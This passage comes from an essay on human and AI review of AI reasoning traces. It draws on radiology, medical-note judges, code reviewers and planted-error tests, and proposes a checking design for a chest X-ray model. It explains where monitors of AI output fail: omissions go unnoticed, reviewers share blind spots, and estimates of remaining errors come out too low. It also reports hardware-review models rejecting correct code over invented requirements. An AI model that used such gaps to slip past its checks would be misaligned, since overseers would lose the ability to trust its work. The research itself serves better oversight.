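Most steps that a capable model writes are correct, which may itself make the wrong ones easier to miss. In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Brunyé and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. In another study they describe, radiologists missed substantially more abnormalities when cases were mixed into their regular work, where fewer than 1% of patients had the disease, than when the same cases appeared in a laboratory set where half did. Airport screeners show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

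People who rarely find a target give up sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target. Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, showed that expectation alone can produce both changes. They gave 84 students the same search task, with one or two targets on every screen. They told one group this and told the other that a screen could contain "up to two". The second group gave up sooner, found fewer targets and raised fewer false alarms. The students never learned whether their answers were right, and the difference lasted throughout the experiment. Finding few targets seemed to confirm the second group's expectation that there were few to find.

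Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention.

None of these experiments involved written reasoning, so nobody knows how large the effect is for people who check it. But the situation is similar, because a model's errors become rarer as it improves, and reviewers may then catch a smaller share of them. If 10 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a reviewer who catches 93% of errors would miss about one, and a reviewer who catches 70% would miss three. Reviewers also seldom learn which errors they missed, so, like the students, they have little reason to change their habits.

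The people who labelled the mathematics steps in PRM800K probably had less trouble with this, because Lightman and colleagues mostly gave them solutions with wrong answers. Their accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well people would check a model that is nearly always right.

### Doctors who see an AI's answer

A reviewer may also drift towards the AI's conclusion, a tendency called automation bias. The clearest experimental evidence for it comes from mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but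 only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

Experience gave more protection against AI errors in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers called 63% of scans unremarkable without the AI system, but only 23% when it wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

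*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice given to doctors, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI-generated. The paper also cites a study in which incorrect computer prompts led image readers to miss cancers they had found without help.

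However, people sometimes agree with a wrong AI without deferring to it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's. Only 12 of those 93 diagnoses had been right before the AI's help, and the other 81 had already been wrong. The paper's counts imply that pathologists working alone were wrong on about 17% of all diagnoses, but on at least two-thirds of those the AI also got wrong. This means the pathologists were least able to correct the AI on the diagnoses where it was wrong. The counts don't establish whether these cases were simply difficult or the AI had learned some of the same mistakes as the pathologists.

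Some experts make the opposite mistake and give AI too little weight. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the rate of clear automation bias was only about 7%, and pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, gained nothing from them. The radiologists failed to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a radiologist and the AI have both relied on the same misleading shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

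Second readers can even be more likely to correct an AI's mistake than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI system as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

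These results differ too much to give a single rate at which people defer to AI. One possible reason is whether people form their own view before seeing the AI's. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already done so when they saw the AI's suggestion, whereas someone checking a reasoning trace normally reads the AI's conclusion before reaching their own.

### AI judges and missing facts

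People cannot read everything that AI systems write, so developers often use another model to check it. Medical notes are a good test of this approach because many of the errors in them are omissions. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54–86% of the errors. The usual safeguard is an AI judge, a model that reads the transcript and the note and reports any problems.

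Fox and colleagues first needed notes with nothing important missing. They could not use clinicians' notes, because each of the 98 they checked differed from its transcript in at least one material way. In the larger of the two collections, most of the differences were missing facts. So they listed facts from each transcript and repaired the notes to match. They then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. The main test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with added or altered content and 112 complete ones.

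Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge. The versions differed in whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often each version rated a flawed note below the intact version of the same note, counting ties as half. The rates were 79–94% for notes with added or altered content and 50–63% for notes with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

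In practice, a judge sees one note at a time and decides whether to flag it. The table compares two of the eight judges with two methods that worked better. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Checker | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge giving a score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| Judge answering yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
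| Separate steps: list the facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| Single prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

Both judges in the first two rows were told to look for missing information. Changing how the judge answered mostly shifted its threshold, so it flagged more of both the complete and incomplete notes, or fewer of both. Rewording the instructions, taking more votes and using software to search for a better prompt did not produce a usable detector either. In one case, an explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13% to 26% without more false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of complete notes.

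Replacing open-ended review with a series of specific questions restored detection. In the third method, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether the note contains each fact. The system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. The fourth method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, written by an automatic optimiser, and works only if the model can reason before answering. The two methods discriminate about equally well and differ mainly in threshold, although the d′ values are rough because there were only three and seven false alarms.

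The better of the two missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. In 57 notes, the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The third method flagged none of these and the fourth flagged four, though such omissions probably do the least harm. The third method was also worse than the ordinary judges at recognising added or altered content. On real notes from commercial scribes, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which reviewers had found nothing wrong, though some of that 22% may have contained omissions the reviewers had missed.

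Fox and colleagues did not test people, but they cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. One study of a different task is thin evidence, but it suggests that omissions may not be especially hard for people to catch when they check text. Physicians probably know what a message to a patient should contain, which may have helped them notice omissions.

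### Why missing items are hard to find

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same imbalance in answer keys. Each key listed the words that can express a particular meaning. The researchers added two wrong words to some keys, removed two correct words from others, left the rest alone and asked models to make corrections. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, caught 71% of the wrongly added words but restored only 10% of the removed ones. A version about ten times larger restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for every key that was already complete. (A few of those may have been right, because the dictionary behind the keys has gaps.)

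Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what each task requires. A reviewer checking a word on the list only has to judge whether it has the right meaning, but to find a missing word, the reviewer has to think of it first. Confirming that nothing is missing means thinking of every candidate and checking each one, which amounts to writing the key again. This limit applies to people too. Even a reviewer who judges every word perfectly cannot be sure that a key is complete after considering only some of the possible words, unless other information, such as the correct number of entries, establishes that it is.

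Their other experiments support this. When models had to pick out the words in a list of 15 that met a simple rule, such as containing a double letter, they did much better if they judged the words one at a time than if they wrote out the whole set. They nearly always got the set right when they were allowed to write the rule as a short program and run it on the list. So they could express the rule correctly but were poor at producing everything that satisfied it.

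But having to think of candidates cannot be the whole explanation. In one test, the researchers showed GPT-5.1 all 15 words and the rule, so it did not have to think of any candidates. It restored 64% of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys. The difference of nine points could be chance, whereas the corresponding difference for wrongly added words was 30 points.

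In one experiment, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge a ready-made list of facts but still asked for a single overall score. The list closed only about a third of the gap between that judge and a system that checked every fact separately. A checker seems to need both a list of items to check and a requirement to judge each one separately. Nartker and colleagues found something similar in people, who missed far fewer targets when asked a yes-or-no question about each one by name than when asked a general question.

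Fox and colleagues also cite an explanation specific to language models. These models work by attending to parts of a text, and a gap gives them nothing to attend to. If so, letting a model work through the candidates in writing should help, and sometimes it does. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's score for picking out the right words rose from 0.67 to 0.98 out of 1. Reasoning did not improve the tests the model wrote for programs, where no simple rule generates all the requirements.

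### AI reviewers that find many errors

AI checkers do very well at some other tasks. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI systems with human reviewers on 600 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. One of the systems, Reviewer2, found 64% of the known critical flaws, while human reviews averaged 31%. Only about 4% of the flaws it reported were invalid, although Phan and colleagues regard that figure as a minimum. Of the other four systems, one found slightly more critical flaws than the human reviews and three found fewer.

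The "known" flaws were those that at least one human or AI reviewer had raised and that another model then judged valid. This avoids treating human reviews as complete, but it leaves out any flaw that every reviewer missed, so the share of all the flaws in the papers could be much lower than 64%. The human figure also describes individual reviews. About 84% of the flaws that people raised were each raised by only one reviewer, so several people reading the same paper should find considerably more flaws than one person would.

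In computer hardware, AI reviewers err in the opposite direction from the judges of medical notes, by rejecting correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models the written specification for a circuit and a piece of code meant to implement it. Each of the 114 specifications had one correct and one faulty version of the code, confirmed by simulation. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but the 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

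A low miss rate can reflect a low threshold for rejecting code. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty code but rejected 59% of the correct code, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%, for a d′ of about 3.9. Mahmud found that models rejected correct code because they misapplied rules of the language, objected to newer but legal features, or invented requirements that were not in the specification. The models did better when they wrote their reasons before their verdict.

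Half of the code in this test was faulty. If only 10 of 1,000 pieces were faulty, Claude Haiku 5.5 would catch nearly all of them and wrongly reject about 18 correct ones. GPT-4.1 would wrongly reject about 580, so many that an engineer would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

A reviewer can also reject faulty work without understanding what is wrong with it. Mahmud checked the reasons the models gave and found that 94% of their correct rejections named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty code and correctly explained the fault in only 41% of it. In process supervision, such a reviewer could correctly reject a step but train the model on a mistaken explanation of the error.

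The hardware reviewers could check the code for missing functions against specific sentences in a specification, much as Fox and colleagues' better methods checked a note against a list of facts. Reviewers of research papers have no such document, but they know what a sound study normally includes and can check whether it is there. The judges of medical notes had a complete transcript but had to decide for themselves which parts belonged in the note. The reviewers of answer keys usually had only a definition.

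The errors a study can detect also depend on how researchers establish the truth. The simulations could expose a fault that every model had accepted, but the pool of reviewers' comments could not. Studies of medical images are often closer to the pooled comments, because their reference is frequently what a group of experts reported.

### Checking a trace step by step

Suppose a model's trace for a chest X-ray reads: "There is a nodule in the left lung. The heart is a normal size. The right lung is clear." A checker who has the image can test the first statement by looking at one place and the second by measuring the heart. To confirm the third, which looks equally simple, the checker has to search the whole lung for anything that might be wrong. This repeats the radiologist's task, so the checker may make the same errors, perhaps more often after reading that the lung is clear.

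Step-by-step checking is therefore best at catching false statements that conflict with something the checker can consult, such as a calculation, a specification or a particular part of an image. It can also catch steps that contradict one another. Checkers can still miss these errors if they are rare or sound plausible. When labellers stop at the first wrong step, nobody judges the later ones.

A checker tends to overlook findings that the trace leaves out, and to accept broad statements that everything else is normal and mistakes the checker would also have made. It can also accept a step that is true in itself but that the model or expert produced to fit a conclusion already reached, as Norman and colleagues' radiologists did with signs of bronchiolitis.

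A reviewer can catch some omissions by listing what should be there and checking each item. For medical notes, the list can be taken from the transcript, but for an X-ray, someone has to produce it by looking at the image. A standard list of organs would remind the checker to look at the bones, which are not mentioned in the trace, but only a fresh reading of the image can add an unreported nodule to the list. A radiologist with the same habits, or a model trained on the same reports, may also miss the nodule.

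## Trials of safeguards

A list of places to look is an obvious remedy for readers who stop searching an image too soon or never look at part of it. Radiologists have considered similar remedies since the 1960s. According to Adamo and colleagues, Tuddenham, one of the first to describe satisfaction of search, wanted radiologists to search films systematically, for example from left to right, and suggested training them with an automatic scanning device.

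### Checklists and a fixed order of search

The first hint that a checklist might help came from the experiment in which talking aloud weakened satisfaction of search. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) had 20 readers describe what they were looking at as they read 58 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The nodule did not reduce the area under the readers' ROC curves, although a smaller effect remained when the researchers compared individual misses. The researchers suspected that each reader had made up an informal checklist to help with the talking.

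Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* ("SOS" stands for "satisfaction of search"), then gave 20 radiologists a formal checklist. It began with an overall impression of the film and then the lungs, following the order in which readers in the talking experiment had most often searched. The nodule did not reduce these radiologists' accuracy either. But they read less accurately whether or not the nodule was there, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked their way through the same X-rays.

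The two groups took part in separate experiments, and neither included ordinary reading for comparison, so the checklist may have made its users worse than usual, or talking may have made the others better. Berbaum and his colleagues suspect that an imposed list interferes with a radiologist's own way of searching. This would fit Swensson's finding that radiologists judge subtle abnormalities better when they read freely than when they answer questions about named features.

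Eighteen of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming, according to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*. The half who said they would consider using one had read less accurately with it than the others (0.64 against 0.71) and had shown a larger satisfaction of search effect.

One practical problem was that the radiologists had to look away from the image to use the list. Berbaum and Krupinski avoided this with a spoken checklist that guided 20 radiologists as they searched 64 X-rays. The added nodule still made the radiologists much more reluctant to report other abnormalities. A fixed search order can direct a reader's eyes to the right place, but it does not change how much evidence the reader needs before reporting an abnormality. The researchers still thought it useful for organising a search, particularly for students.

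A checklist did not help trainees in a hospital study either. AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents* describes a reporting template for facial CT scans that two training programmes in New York adopted to reduce missed abnormalities. The researchers compared the year before the template was introduced with the six months after and found no improvement. The comparison cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

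Checklists have done better in radiotherapy, where medical physicists check treatment plans before a patient receives radiation. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, an automated system produced the plans, so the task resembles checking a model's work. Eight physicists found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. They all worked without it first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a separate comparison, eight trainees without the checklist found 21 of 40 errors (53%) and six trainees with it found 21 of 30 (70%), but the difference could be chance (p = 0.08).

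The results probably differ because people can list most of the possible errors in a treatment plan, but no usable list could cover everything that might be abnormal in a chest X-ray. A checklist for an AI's reasoning trace should therefore work best on omissions that someone can name in advance, such as a trace that never mentions the bones. The models that checked medical notes against a list of facts from the transcript improved in much the same way. Neither result suggests that a checklist would help a reviewer see a faint nodule.

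### Second readers

A second reader can catch things that no list mentions. Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Why we still miss breast cancers*, describe two such cases from an institution where two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. One cancer was visible in only one of the two standard views, and the other lay near the edge of the image. In each case, only the second reader reported the cancer. The cases show how double reading can help, but not how often both readers miss the same cancer, because a cancer that both had missed would not have illustrated that benefit.

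Evidence from larger studies is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that second opinions on tissue samples and medical images varied in how well they caught errors. In one study, extra independent readings of screening mammograms modestly increased the number of cancers found. The main drawback is that another specialist must spend time reading every image, and most are normal.

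A second reader adds more when the readers make different mistakes. Suppose each reader misses 30 of every 100 abnormalities, and a hospital acts on anything that at least one reader reports. The table compares readers whose misses are unrelated with readers who all miss the same 20 abnormalities and each miss another 10 at random (author's calculation).

| Number of readers | Missed by the whole group, if misses are unrelated | Missed by the whole group, if 20 misses are shared |
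|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 20 |

Two readers whose misses are unrelated do better than five or even fifty who share a blind spot. Adding readers also adds false alarms, so a hospital that keeps recruiting people with the same blind spot pays more for almost no benefit.

Hiding the first report from the second reader is an easy way to stop the first conclusion from influencing the second. It doesn't remove the effect of habits that both readers acquired in training, or of a request that tells both to look for nodules. To address these, the hospital has to give the second reader a different question or choose a reader with different training.

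An AI system is one possible safeguard. Chotai and colleagues describe a mammogram that a radiologist called normal on a particularly busy day. Software later marked a suspicious area and gave it a 38% likelihood of malignancy, and a biopsy found an aggressive cancer. Software does not get tired, so it should not miss things because of fatigue. Whether it shares radiologists' other misses depends partly on how its developers labelled the training images.

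Sweden's MASAI trial tested AI support on a large scale. Researchers randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which an AI system scored each mammogram, with one radiologist reading most of them and two reading those with the highest scores. Screening detected more cancers in the AI group, with far fewer readings by radiologists. The latest results, from 2026, show that women in this group were no more likely to be diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds.

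Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds are a valuable measure because they can reveal tumours that the radiologists and the AI both missed, although some will have been invisible or absent at screening. The trial compared whole procedures, and radiologists could see the AI's output when they read, so it is good evidence for that way of organising screening but weaker evidence about which kinds of human miss the AI corrected. The system also looked for only one disease, which is a much narrower task than checking everything in a reasoning trace.

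### A second model with an open question

Shin tested whether a second model, which is far cheaper than a second radiologist, could remedy the omissions that narrow requests cause. GPT-4o mini first wrote a report on a lung nodule in each of 24 written scenarios that also contained a dangerous second finding, and it omitted that finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description of the scan and an instruction to flag any omitted critical finding, and it caught all 24.

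To check that this critic was not raising an alarm on every case, Shin gave it 24 matched scenarios with no dangerous finding besides the nodule. It raised a false alert in three of them (12%). In one, it disputed the report's classification of the nodule and the recommended follow-up. In the other two, it objected that the report did not state that something was normal or unchanged. It did not invent a dangerous finding in any of the three.

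The sample is small, and the 24 scenarios contained only six different dangerous findings. Even if the scenarios were independent, a perfect score out of 24 would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 86%, and three false alerts would be compatible with a true false-alert rate from about 3% to 32%.

False alerts matter more when dangerous omissions are rare. Suppose the critic reviews 1,000 reports, of which 10 omit something dangerous, and it performs as it did in the experiment. It would raise 10 correct alerts and about 124 false ones, so a doctor would have to read about 13 alerts to find each real omission. This may be worthwhile when the omission is a collapsed lung. But doctors may stop paying attention if they keep getting alerts that a report doesn't say a nodule is stable.

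The critic was a different model from the first and had a different instruction. The instruction alone was probably enough, because when Shin asked GPT-4o mini an open question about scenarios of this kind, it too reported nearly every dangerous finding. If the instruction is enough, a developer could get most of the benefit by running the same model twice, once on the task and once with an open question.

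The critic also read text that stated the dangerous finding outright, so it did not have to search an image. Shin's models missed some of the stars added to images even when asked to describe everything. A critic can only recover what it can detect, so the perfect score applies to omissions caused by the request and does not show that a critic would catch a perceptual miss.

### A different model or a fresh start

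Another safeguard is to put the same question to a different reviewer, to catch errors that a model overlooks in its own work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of software-related writing in Korean: ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. Each then received one planted error of each of five types, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150 errors. Models reviewed the pieces in ten arrangements, and software matched their complaints to the planted errors.

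Reviewing its work in a new conversation did little by itself to help Claude find errors. It found 27% of the planted errors on average, compared with 28% when it reviewed the work in the same conversation. A smaller share of its complaints were unfounded in the new conversation, but the difference on a score combining both measures could be due to chance. The comparison was also imperfect because Claude could not see the original request in the new conversation. When Claude reviewed the work a second time in the same conversation, it did worse than in a new one, finding 23% of the errors and making more unfounded complaints.

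A different model found partly different errors. Song compared one fresh review by Claude with one by GPT-5.4, neither of which had access to the original request. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 (41%) of the 85 errors that at least one of them found, and neither found the remaining 65.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by at least one |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
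| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4, on the same 145 errors | 82 of 145 (57%) |

The mixed pair beat two reviews by Claude (p = 0.006) but did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined, so some of the mixed pair's advantage may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper and less capable model, did not help. It found only 20% of the errors even when it saw the original request.

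The two models also missed the same errors more often than independent reviewers would. If their misses had been independent, GPT-5.4 would have missed 57% of the 94 errors that Claude missed, or about 54. It missed 65. Some errors are probably harder for any model to notice. Missing functions were among them, as one might expect from the studies of medical notes. When it had the original request, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the false statements but only 21% of the missing functions.

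A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. The outside reviewers made 1,995 complaints that matched no planted error. An automatic classification found 136 in which the reviewer had treated a feature or tool as non-existent, perhaps because the reviewer's training data did not cover it. Many of the other unmatched complaints may have been correct, since nobody had checked the pieces for errors besides the planted ones.

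Song's figures may exaggerate the benefit of a second model. The matching software compared complaints with descriptions written in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the software may have missed some of Claude's matches. The 57% is also the highest result among the possible mixed pairs, which ranged from 45% to 57%, while pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30% to 43%. Song did not have anyone check the matches by hand.

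A developer's two reviews should differ in something likely to affect what they miss, and the extra reviewer has to be good at the task. Starting a fresh conversation is easy but changes little. Using a different model takes one more call, and the model has to be tested on the kind of omission that matters, because Song's experiment involved neither images nor medical reasoning.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

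Song knew that 65 errors had escaped both reviewers because the errors were planted; in ordinary work, nobody would know how many were missed. Airport security agencies have the same problem, because real weapons are too rare for them to measure how often screeners miss one. They use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If the screener raises an alarm, the software displays a message that the weapon was a test. The agencies can then measure the miss rate, and screeners get practice and feedback.

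Taylor describes a study in which researchers removed a collarbone from chest X-rays. Without a cue, about 40% of radiologists noticed. When the request said that the doctor was looking for spreading cancer, which often affects bones, 83% noticed. The study tested whether readers would notice that something was missing, which is the kind of test that reviewers of reasoning traces most need.

To test such reviewers, a developer could start with an X-ray with well-established findings and a trace that describes them all. The developer would leave one copy of the trace intact, remove a finding from another, and add a false statement to a third. The intact copy would show how often reviewers complain without cause. Scoring the other two separately would keep good performance on false statements from hiding poor performance on omissions.

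Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted omissions, or 75%. With 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 84%. If the same reviewer has also caught 30 genuine omissions, a simple estimate of the total is 30 / 0.75 = 40, which means the reviewer missed about 10. This works only if the planted omissions are as hard to notice as the genuine ones. If the developer deletes large tumours while the model's real errors involve faint nodules, the estimated number of missed omissions will be far too low.

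Using the overlap between two reviewers' findings, instead of planted errors, to estimate how many errors remain can give a figure that is far too low. In Song's results, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, including 35 of the 56 (62.5%) that Claude found. If GPT-5.4 had found 62.5% of all errors, there would have been about 102 (64 / 0.625). The two reviewers together found 85, so a developer would conclude that only about 17 remained. There were actually 150 errors, so 65 remained (author's calculation from Song's counts). The estimate is too low because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, so the overlap overstates the share of all errors that each one finds.

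Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Reviewers who know about them may expect more errors, search longer and need less evidence before reporting one, as people did when they expected more targets on a screen. This might help, but the score would then apply only to reviewers who expect tests. Hospitals would also have to make sure no planted error stayed in a patient's record.

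There is good evidence that planted errors work as a measuring tool, since much of what researchers know about human and AI reviewers comes from them. These experiments did not test whether regularly planting errors would keep people alert when they review AI reasoning.

### A design for a chest X-ray model

Developers could combine these safeguards for a model that reads chest X-rays and writes out its reasoning. Researchers have tested most of them in some form, but the combination is still a proposal.

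| Part | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled expert findings | In people: extra independent readings find more cancers | Keeping findings that only one expert reported until other evidence settles them |
| Separate open-ended pass | In models: a critic recovered omissions from written scenarios | Hiding the first trace from the second model, and using the method on real X-rays |
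| Matched single- and double-finding tests | In people: experiments with and without an added nodule | Running the same tests on models |
| Later outcomes | In models: comparisons of X-ray software with CT scans | Following up a random sample of patients, including those with normal reports |
| Planted errors | In people and models: one-off experiments | Continuous tests of whoever reviews the traces |

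In a trial of pooled expert findings, several radiologists would read each training image separately. As Taylor recommends, the design would include an initial reading without knowledge of why the doctor ordered the image, then a focused reading informed by the patient's history. The second reading is necessary because a relevant history raised experienced radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays from 38% to 84% in one study that Taylor cites.

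The developers would record how many radiologists reported each finding and keep findings that only one reported, because a majority vote removes whatever most experts overlook. They also would not record an unmentioned finding as absent. In *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, a radiologist reviewed 40 chest X-rays and their reports and found effusions, collapsed lung tissue and enlarged hearts that were visible but unreported. The reports had covered many of the lung findings only with the phrase "stable findings". Most of the omissions were routine, such as signs of ageing, but a model cannot infer that from the report.

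Reading each of hundreds of thousands of X-rays several times would be too expensive. A developer could reserve repeat readings for a test set and a small part of the training data, chosen to include places where experts often miss things.

After the main model has written its trace, a second model would receive the image and an open-ended request to list everything abnormal. Unlike Shin's critic, it would not see the first report, because people who see an AI's conclusion tend to shift towards it, and models may do the same. Software would then compare the two models' findings, and a radiologist would look at the image wherever they differed.

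This arrangement can catch a nodule that only one of the models reports. If both models were trained on the same reports, both may miss the nodule, and neither will flag it for the radiologist. Developers should therefore choose the second model by measuring which planted and confirmed findings it catches that the main model misses, rather than assuming that a model from a different company will make different errors.

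The second model could also read a copy of the image with the reported nodule digitally erased. Adamo and colleagues describe a laboratory search experiment in which people who had found one target later saw the same display without it. The participants then found the remaining target as often as when it had been the only target from the start. This approach has not been tested on models, and erasing a nodule could also remove part of another abnormality or leave a mark that the model mistakes for disease.

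**Matched single- and double-finding tests.** Before release, the developers would test whether adding a nodule makes the model miss another abnormality, using the matched design from the radiology experiments. The test has to measure both sensitivity and threshold, because the added nodule changed only the radiologists' threshold in a 2015 study by Berbaum and colleagues. The invented numbers below show how two models with the same drop in hits could need different fixes.

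| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, no added nodule | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Model A, nodule added | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Model B, nodule added | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |

Model A can still tell abnormal from normal, but its threshold for reporting a finding has risen. Its developers could change the instruction or lower the threshold, and accept more false alarms. Model B has become worse at telling abnormal from normal, so lowering its threshold would recover some of the missed findings but add more false alarms for each one than in Model A. Model B needs better training or better images.

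Expert agreement cannot reveal a finding that all the experts missed, so a trial needs evidence from outside the original reading. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* offers a model for this. It compared AI readings of chest X-rays with CT scans taken within 14 days, or within two days for conditions that change quickly, such as fluid around the lung. Radiologists used the CT to establish what was there, then went back to the X-ray to decide whether the abnormality was visible on it, so that abnormalities nobody could have seen on the X-ray did not count as AI errors.

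The CT readings covered seven kinds of abnormality, not including breast masses. A narrow list is reasonable for comparing software, but it would give the reference readers the same attentional set that led radiologists to miss a breast cancer while marking nodules. In the proposed design, the CT readers would have to look for anything abnormal and make their first decision about visibility without seeing the AI's output.

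Many patients with unnoticed disease get neither a biopsy nor a CT scan, so the developers would also need to follow a random sample of patients whose reports were normal. Scanning healthy people exposes them to radiation for little benefit, so the developers would mostly have to check later medical records, which takes years and misses abnormalities that never cause trouble.

To test whether the full design is worth the expense, a hospital could randomly assign X-rays to it or to a simpler design in which the same model reads each image twice, once for the doctor's question and once for anything abnormal. The main measure would be the number of visible abnormalities, confirmed by later evidence, that were missing from the final report. The hospital would also count false alarms and radiologists' time. The simpler design is a demanding comparison because Shin's results suggest that an open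 question provides much of the benefit, and Song's suggest that two reviews by one capable model can come close to a mixed pair.
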